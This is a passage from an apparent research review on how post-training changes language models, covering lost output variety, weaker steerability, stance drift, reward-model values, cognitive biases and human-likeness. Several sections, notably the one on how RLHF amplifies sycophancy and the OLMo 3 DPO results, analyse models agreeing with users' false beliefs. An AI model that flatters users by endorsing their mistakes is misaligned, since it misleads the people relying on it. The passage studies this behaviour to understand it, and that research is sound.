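Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and note that published values of β usually lie between 0.01 and 0.1. The exponent is then between 10 and 100, so an option preferred by only a slim majority can receive nearly all the probability.

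The derivation assumes that the reference model does not strongly favour A or B. If the reference model favours B by 100 to 1, the same preferences and the same β leave A with only about 37%. The derivation also assumes a KL penalty and training that reaches the optimum, though developers often stop well before that. It assumes that nobody rescales the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. Finally, the derivation assumes that the prompt gives no clue about who is asking. If the prompt does, the reward model can learn a different preference for each group, and each group then gets the answer that its own majority prefers.

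Whether the result is a distortion depends on why the raters disagreed. If 40% of them really prefer B, a model that answers A 98% of the time badly underrepresents them. If everyone prefers A and 40% of the labels are mistakes, 98% is closer to what people want than 60%. The formula gives the same result in both cases. Slocum and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which raters disagree about 37% of the time, and they accept that much of this disagreement is probably random error.

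Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second explanation, since a heavier penalty brings the 98% back towards 60%. But Slocum and colleagues make a good point about the remedy. A single weight, β, controls both parts of the KL divergence, which are the entropy of the new model's answers and how improbable those answers are under the reference model. Raising β to keep more variety therefore also keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

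Their alternative gives the entropy its own weight, α, which replaces β in the exponent applied to people's preferences. When α = 1 and the reference model gives each answer equal probability, an answer that 60% of people prefer makes up 60% of the model's answers. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, quality fell when α was too high, and the best results came from settings between the standard method and proportional representation.

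### How much variety each stage removes

In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the largest loss of variety came during SFT, before the preference optimisation that the formula describes. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three published training routes. Think, the reasoning version, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. Instruct answers directly, and its SFT data comes from more sources. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, creative writing and contested topics. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

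| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The median for RL-Zero was 94%. Across all tasks, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models.

SFT can make a model's answers less varied even without disagreement among raters. If the example answers are alike, the answers of a model that fits them well will be alike too. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger base models gave more varied answers than smaller ones, but that larger post-trained models gave less varied answers, and that adding post-training examples reduced variety further. This supports the explanation, because larger models fit the examples more closely.

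Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the training data determines when models lose variety. This is plausible, but their two main routes are not independent. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after Think's own SFT, which had already caused a 62% loss, so Instruct's 38% loss is a partial recovery. Instruct's broader data may have restored some of the variety, or retraining an already narrow model on almost any new data might have done so. Telling these explanations apart would require running Instruct's SFT directly on the base model.

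The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety partly because training had changed them so little. They answered 50–61% of school mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Some losses of variety were also much larger than the average. On general instructions, the RL-Zero model trained with a mixture of rewards kept only about 49% of the base model's variety.

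Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A model that gets half its answers wrong will usually get them wrong in different ways, and learning to answer correctly removes that variation. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured embedding distance using only the correct answers. On mathematics, 57–64% of the loss remained. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% remained, while on one of the coding tests less than 10% did. Post-training can therefore make correct answers more uniform on some tasks and mostly remove errors on others.

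This correction requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for contested topics. The Think model lost 78% of its embedding distance on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes such topics. But when a classifier judged whether pairs of answers supported or contradicted each other, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. Think's answers may still have expressed several opinions in similar terms, or they may simply have been inconsistent, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Embedding distance is a poor guide here because essays for and against a policy share most of their vocabulary and subject matter.

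They also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing, by making the Think models skip it. They report that this did not restore variety on any task. Their detailed results mostly agree, except on summarisation. On short summaries of online posts, the final model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. Summaries of news articles also became more varied, but their quality fell sharply, so some of the gain may be variety among bad summaries.

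### Whether users can still ask for another view

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it with an instruction. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, investigated whether training a model towards one set of values damages its ability to follow such instructions, which they call in-context steerability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

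They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to always choose the same end of a dimension, with separate runs for each end of six dimensions. They then tested the models on questions held out of training, which included all those about work and family. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained end on nearly every held-out question, even when no instruction asked for it.

The researchers next described one end in the prompt and told the models to answer accordingly. At first, the models could answer according to either end. As training went on, they increasingly gave answers matching the trained end, whichever end the prompt described. DPO and RLHF had the same effect, which was stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

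A model might fail this test because it refuses to give the other answer or because it can no longer identify it. To separate these causes, Dierking and colleagues asked the models only to identify the answer that matched a description. This ability declined at about the same rate as steerability. They then gave the fully trained Llama models a little extra training on these identification questions. Identification and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. The identification and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

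The experiment shows that one-sided training can cause this loss, but it probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary post-training. Every training question rewarded the same kind of answer, so a model could ignore the rest of the prompt and still be rewarded. Real post-training includes many examples in which the right answer depends on the user's instructions. The loss also appeared later in written answers than in multiple-choice ones, and some models that no longer picked the other option could still argue for it in writing.

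*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also found that released instruction-tuned models adapted less well to information in the prompt than the pretrained models they came from. In all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, the instruction-tuned models' probabilities matched the actual frequency of answers less closely (they were less well calibrated). But the paper introduced a form of post-training designed to keep the ability to adapt to the prompt, and models trained this way predicted answers better than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. The loss therefore results from how developers usually post-train models, and other training can avoid it.

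### Predicting what people do

Social scientists increasingly use language models in place of human participants, so it matters whether the models' responses vary and can adapt to a particular person. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, in order. Each model reads everything up to a choice, and its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the option the person picked. The best model tested, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the person's choice.

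The study expresses the effect of post-training as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Post-trained models predicted people worse than base models did, by an average d of 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. These effects are small, since psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 small, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The main results use plain text for both models. Adding the chat template made the post-trained models' predictions worse, so an unfamiliar format doesn't explain the gap.

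The gap between instruction-tuned Qwen models and their base models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap may have widened because newer assistants improved less than their base models, not because they predict people worse than older assistants do. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference, with d between −0.02 and 0.02.

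Shapira and colleagues found a more lopsided result in strategic games. They used 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation, and repeated play of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. For each game, they calculated the correlation between people's decisions and the probabilities predicted by each model in a pair, one base and one post-trained. Across 120 pairs, the base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1.

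Those figures come from giving each model its usual format. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. The difference in format therefore inflates the headline ratio, but most of the base models' advantage remains when the format is the same. The reported p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not, since 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models. The more persuasive evidence is that base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

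The advantage reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 at predicting choices in games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 at predicting choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

Results on survey questions are also mixed. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and scored models on how well they predicted the distribution of those answers. A score of 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common, and 100 is a perfect match. Instruction tuning raised scores on questions where most people agreed and lowered them where opinion was divided. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, better instruction-following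 and lower entropy. Overall, the larger post-trained models scored higher than their base versions, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 13.3 to 27.6.

This result comes from a different kind of test than the Psych-201 result, which it seems to contradict. Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B, because post-trained models did much better that way. Stated percentages measure how well a model can describe the spread of people's answers, whereas token probabilities measure how well its own choices imitate those answers. For example, a model can correctly state that opinion is split 60 to 40 and still give the majority answer 98% of the time when asked for its own choice.

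### Certainty, norms and history

One explanation for the loss of likeness is that post-trained models are just more certain. Suppose people choose A 60% of the time. A base model that also gives A 60% has an average score of 0.67 on the Psych-201 measure, where lower is better. A post-trained model that gives A 98% scores 1.58, although both models give A the higher probability.

If greater certainty were the whole explanation, the two models would agree on the most likely choice and predict the same share of choices correctly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found that, in experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models were also less accurate. Post-training must therefore have changed which choice they ranked as most likely, at least sometimes. The lottery results are also evidence against certainty as the only cause. In that test, the models had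 to predict the share of people who chose each option, which should be hard for an overconfident model, yet the post-trained models did better.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pulls models towards normative answers, which describe what people should do rather than what they do. Human choices in the one-shot games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The predictions of post-trained models correlated with this equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. In repeated games people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and raters are unlikely to reward a model for such behaviour. Training would then make this behaviour less probable, according to the formula for the RLHF optimum.

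This account fits the reversal better than certainty does, but "normative" covers two standards. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best choice in game theory is to betray the other player, while a rater would probably approve of cooperating. Shapira and colleagues use the game-theory standard to explain the one-shot games and the rater-approval standard to explain the repeated ones. Because the account can draw on either standard, it can fit a wide range of results. Games in which the two standards predict different choices would provide a sharper test.

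Another possibility is that post-trained models make less use of the history in the prompt. A transcript of a repeated game contains the player's earlier decisions, and pretraining teaches models to continue patterns in text. Most of a Psych-201 transcript also records what the same person has already done. A difference in the use of history would explain why base models trail post-trained models in the first round and lead from the second, and it fits the evidence on steerability. Shapira and colleagues leave the use of history as an open question. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the player's earlier decisions with someone else's, which should hurt the base models' performance more.

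More than one of these explanations probably applies. The training objective leads to greater certainty, which appears in the measurements of variety, but greater certainty cannot explain the drop in accuracy or why post-trained models do better in some settings.

### When developers want to lose human error

A model scores higher on likeness to people if it makes the mistakes that people make. If most participants misjudge a probability, a model that predicts the right answer does badly on Psych-201. Reasoning was one of the two areas where the dataset showed the largest gap, as a developer who trains a model to reason correctly would expect. Someone who asks an assistant about a loan or a medical test wants the correct answer, even if the typical participant would have chosen a different one.

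In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 2 models on changes of wording known to sway people, such as replacing a neutral question with one that begins "Wouldn't you agree". These changes generally affected the chat models less than the base models. Tjuatja and colleagues point out that this may be desirable in a model meant to resist bias, but not in one meant to stand in for survey respondents. The chat models also reacted more strongly than the base models to typing errors, which people mostly ignore. When both a base model and its chat version reacted, the chat version reacted more strongly in 23 of 29 cases.

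A model can also become more accurate as it becomes less varied. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had four matched pairs of base and post-trained models rate translations from 0 to 9. The base models spread their ratings widely, while the post-trained models repeatedly gave scores near 8. The post-trained models' ratings still correlated better with human judgments in 24 of 28 combinations of model and language pair, so much of the base models' variety was noise. But extreme bunching did reduce accuracy. For Gemma on English-to-German translations, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

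Developers could also train models to behave more like people. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of Psych-201, predicted human behaviour better than its base model on tasks outside its training data, by an average d of 0.28. Simulated patients for trainee psychiatrists, or simulated voters for testing a policy, would need this kind of training. An assistant would not need it to answer factual questions, but people also ask assistants about immigration and taxes. A minority view on those subjects isn't a mistake, and training that treats it as one removes a view that users may want to hear.

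## Which part of training caused the change

Post-training combines several stages, each with its own data and algorithm, so comparing a base model with its assistant doesn't show what caused a difference between them. For example, Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China appeared during Alibaba's post-training, but their geopolitical test couldn't show whether the example answers, the preference data or the algorithm produced it. Chance could also have contributed, because two training runs on the same data don't give identical models.

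Testing a model after every stage helps narrow down which one caused a change, but each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. If a preference first becomes visible after DPO, DPO may have created it or enlarged one from SFT that was too small to notice. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and all three stages with DPO and GRPO in either order. The researchers normally used balanced data for every stage before the last. Most of their models therefore entered the final stage without a strong preference for either of the two groups being compared, so a preference that appeared afterwards probably came from that stage. Developers rarely balance their SFT data this way, so the method makes the cause clearer but the training less realistic.

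### Stances at each checkpoint

Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, every 100 or 500 training steps and tested each checkpoint on the same 550 questions. The questions come from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, with 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint generates five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic, and the researchers average these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

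The drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a training phase. The drift time is the fraction of the phase's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means the probability had roughly reached that value after a tenth of the phase's steps.

SFT moved stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Llama 3 3B became much more neutral on immigration when the researchers trained it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The drift magnitude was 0.38 and the drift time only 0.09. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, the neutral share rose by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts match the most common stance in each dataset, although neither dataset's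 creators set out to teach opinions. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's are neutral and 67% of Alpaca's are supportive.

In a sample of 500 WildChat examples labelled neutral, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so much of what the model learned may have been GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. The classifier also counts an answer as neutral if it avoids taking a stance, which presumably includes off-topic answers from a base model. Part of Alpaca's effect could therefore be that the model learned to answer the question at all. The "support" label covers support for both abortion and the death penalty, so it doesn't correspond to one political side. Alpaca's lean towards support across all the topics looks more like general agreeableness than an ideology.

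### Preference data with and without a stance

Bhatia and colleagues next applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They used two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows how the probabilities of support and neutrality changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO: support / neutral | DPO: support / neutral | SimPO: support / neutral |
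|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

Most of the changes are well below WildChat's 0.38 shift, but SimPO's 0.27 shift on climate change is larger than the 0.15 shift Alpaca caused on immigration. The researchers' description of these changes as minimal to no drift is therefore too strong.

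They attribute the smaller changes to a low "value gap" in the data, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually take almost the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the formula for the RLHF optimum, in which the log-odds between two answers change only if their rewards differ. If raters never have to choose between stances, the reward model learns little about stance.

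To test the explanation, the researchers built preference data with a large gap. For 9,453 prompts, they had Qwen2.5-72B write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer is always preferred, and in the other the labels are reversed. The table gives the results for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. Each number is the change in the probability of the stance the data favoured.

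| Method | Immigration, support favoured | Immigration, opposition favoured | Abortion, support favoured | Abortion, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference optimisation can change a model's stances if the preference data favours different ones. The finding that SFT sets values and later stages preserve them therefore mainly reflects the datasets usually used. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that was rare after SFT. The immigration result fits this, but on abortion the probability of opposition rose by 0.90, close to a complete reversal.

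The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and the model did change more when they weakened the penalty. But they also followed published recipes and trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO. A higher learning rate makes each training step change the network more, so it may explain some of DPO's larger effect.

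PPO sometimes had a larger effect than DPO. With the Alpaca-trained Llama model and data favouring opposition, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42, compared with 0.11 for DPO, and opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54, compared with 0.31. The paper reports the same magnitudes for an Alpaca-trained Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Until this is resolved, the safest conclusion is that an algorithm's effect depends on its settings and on the model it starts from.

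### Other behaviours at other stages

Evidence from a much larger model also points to SFT. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them SFT but no reinforcement learning. These models scored much like the released ones on a range of safety tests. The team had not expected this, and it warns against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

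Knowing which training stage caused a change doesn't reveal which examples were responsible. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait and training again often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it analysed included expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date. A model could be learning the trait from examples that don't visibly contain it, so the results of filtering can mislead someone looking for a cause.

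Other behaviours appear during preference optimisation. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct for a lean towards harmless options. With plain-text prompts, the lean stayed flat from the base model through SFT, jumped at DPO and did not change during RLVR. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 went through the same stages, but its lean stayed near the base model's value throughout. The Instruct version's preference pairs compare chat answers, while the reasoning version's pairs compare a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's. This suggests that the preference data caused the lean, rather than DPO itself, although SFT also differed between the two versions.

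Sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users who are wrong, can also rise at this stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its rate in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. The researchers then split the DPO data by source and trained on each part separately. In one part, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Splitting the data this way is more informative than comparing checkpoints because the starting model and the algorithm stay the same.

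Bias does not enter a model at a single stage, and some scores barely change from one stage to the next. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, presents pairs of sentences and counts how often the model gives the more stereotyped one a higher probability, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of RLVR. These figures cover only the later stages, and the test uses ready-made sentences instead of answers to a user, so it could miss a change in how the assistant behaves. By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 lost most of its output variety during SFT, while the Instruct version also lost a good deal during DPO.

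### Swapping instruction data between models

Studies of cognitive bias have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about its cause. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) attributed it to instruction tuning. They tested for the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. They also tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. They measured each bias as the share of times a model picks a target answer in a version designed to provoke the bias, minus the share in a control version.

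Most scores rose with tuning. Mistral 7B's certainty effect rose from 0.03 in the base model to 0.29 in the Instruct version. For valid arguments, the belief bias of T5, an older Google model, rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5. One exception was T5's score on one version of a test that adds an inferior product to make an expensive one look better, which fell from 0.02 to −0.18 with tuning. The researchers read the base models' choices from probabilities and the tuned models' choices from written text, so this comparison has the same format problem as other matched pairs.

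Three of the same researchers then varied the base model and the instruction data separately, a method they call cross-tuning (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*). They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets: Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, and Flan, which T5's had used. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 cognitive biases.

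Most of the tests use realistic management decisions. To test for anchoring, for example, the researchers ask what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In the biased version, they first ask whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%, and a higher allocation counts as anchoring. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model leans the opposite way from humans.

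The distance between two models' lists of 32 scores measures how different their biases are. Models trained on the same instruction data should be close together if that data determines the biases, while models with the same pretrained base should be close together if pretraining does. The silhouette score measures how well each grouping fits. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the other group, the model's silhouette value is (b − a) / max(a, b). The silhouette score is the average of these values over all models. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

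| Grouping | Silhouette | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by base model fits better than grouping by instruction data, and only the base-model grouping passes a significance test that shuffles the labels. But its silhouette of 0.104 is low on a scale that goes up to 1, and models with different bases are only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. When the researchers compared answers to individual scenarios instead of averages, both groupings were significant, with silhouettes of 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the data. The result is good evidence that the base model matters more than the choice between these two datasets, but it leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

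Some of the remaining variation comes from the random seed. Three runs of OLMo on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. For T5 trained on Flan, the endowment effect, or overvaluing what one already owns, was +0.34 in one run and −0.37 and −0.51 in the others. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most about two percentage points within each set of three runs. Itzhak and colleagues describe the extra variability of the biases as slight, which is fair for the average over all 32, but another run could reverse the conclusion for particular biases. Most matched-pair studies cannot check this because they have only one released assistant per base model.

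The fine-tuning method is a bigger problem for the causal claim. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a set of added weights (LoRA) and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. They checked that this recovered at least 85% of the improvement on MMLU, but it recovered much less of some biases. The original Flan-T5 scores 0.90 for favouring its own group, 0.86 for status-quo bias and 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, while their version averages 0.19, 0.19 and 0.10. Lighter fine-tuning leaves a model closer to its base, so models are more likely to group by base.

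They partly answer this objection with six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Grouping the models by base model again fitted better than grouping them by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. This is encouraging but not decisive, because six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect fit would occur by chance 10% of the time.

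### Training reward models on identical preferences

Reward models offer another way to separate the effects of the base model from those of the data, because developers usually build them by fine-tuning a language model on preferences. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same preferences still differ depending on the base model. They examined ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, with 54 variants of questions such as the one about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Psychologists call these two dimensions agency and communion.

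Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion over agency overall, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, their ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models.

The ten models came from several developers and had different training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct and trained both on the same preference data with identical settings. The amount of data was of the same order of magnitude as that used for public reward models. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing without closing.

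More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but in runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it became small only at about 100,000 pairs. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. The difference between Llama and Gemma was still large in another group's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities and may also preserve its values.

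Meta and Google had already post-trained the two starting models, so the gap could have come from that training. To check, Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of the pretrained versions and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that the difference existed before post-training, at least for these two dimensions and for one-word answers.

Reward models make it harder to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. RLHF is part of post-training, so any change it makes counts as an effect of post-training in a before-and-after comparison. But some of the reward may come from the pretraining of the model that the developer turned into a reward model. If a developer trains a Llama assistant with a Gemma-based reward model, the assistant could pick up values from Google's pretraining data without being trained on that data.

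### How reward shifts a trait

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives an exact expression for how far a reward moves any trait. Let g(y) be the amount of the trait in answer y, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The trait's new average is therefore the reference average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Z is itself the reference average of exp(r/β), and subtracting the old average of g gives

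change in the trait's average = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the reference model's answers, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to get more weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to agreement with false beliefs. When the KL penalty is strong, the expression is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. As the penalty weakens, the trait's average keeps changing at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with reward over the model's current answers. A trait therefore increases if it accompanies what is rewarded, even if nobody meant to reward it.

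The covariance can change sign along the way. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects the user otherwise. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers get 0, and the rest, which are unusually charming, get 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, compared with 1 for corrections.

| Penalty weight β | Share of answers that agree |
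|---|---|
| No training | 50% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

Training reduces agreement when the penalty is strong, as expected from the average rewards, but when the penalty is weaker, the rare high-scoring answers dominate and most answers agree. The reward and the reference model are the same in every row, so the claim that this reward model causes sycophancy is incomplete without the strength of the penalty.

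The effect of training also depends on the starting model. If every agreeing answer scores 1 more than every correction and β is 1, a model that agreed 50% of the time ends at 73%, while one that agreed 1% of the time ends at 2.7%. Both rise by 1 in log-odds, but the first rise is more than ten times the second in percentage points. So whether two base models responded equally to the same training can depend on whether the change is measured in log-odds or percentage points.

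Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also trace the reward back to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, agreement has the higher average reward if raters' average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correction are positive. The average can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most comparisons, because one strong rejection can outweigh many mild preferences. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

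To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

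The same figures mean that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, but a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version. A minority of prompts can raise average sycophancy, because each prompt's contribution depends on how its rewards are distributed and how undecided the model was. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened in the PPO model. The researchers also instructed the model to agree or to correct, and these answers may score differently from the ones it would give without instructions.

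The covariance account fits the results on stances. The covariance should be small in standard preference data, where stance and preference are almost unrelated, and large in the data with a deliberate gap. The account explains less well why sycophancy in OLMo 3 increased with preference data described as neutral, because the formula leaves out effects that spread from one kind of prompt to another. It also does not cover SFT. The results for WildChat and Alpaca suggest that SFT pulls a trait towards its frequency in the example answers.

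### How pretraining and post-training can both be the cause

The two studies of cognitive bias measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree. Suppose that two base models are each scored on two biases, and that tuning either model on dataset 1 adds 0.5 to both its scores, while tuning it on dataset 2 adds 0.4.

| Invented model | Bias 1 | Bias 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
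| Base B | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| A tuned on dataset 1 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| B tuned on dataset 1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| A tuned on dataset 2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| B tuned on dataset 2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

The two tuned versions of A are 0.14 apart, while A and B tuned on the same dataset are 0.57 apart. Grouping the four tuned models by base model gives a silhouette score of 0.75, and grouping them by dataset gives −0.36. Tuning still moved every score and caused the whole rise in the average, from 0 to between 0.4 and 0.5, so the clustering by base model does not show that the biases come from pretraining.

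Clustering compares tuned models with each other, so it shows what makes their biases differ but doesn't detect a shift they all share. Subtracting the base model's score from the tuned model's score measures the shift, but it gives little evidence about why two tuned models differ. It is reasonable to summarise the first kind of result as "pretraining causes the bias" and the second as "post-training causes the bias", and both can be true of the same models.

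In real models, unlike in the example, the base model can also affect what tuning does, as the cross-tuning results for belief bias on valid arguments show. The tuned scores are averages over three seeds.

| Base model | Before tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
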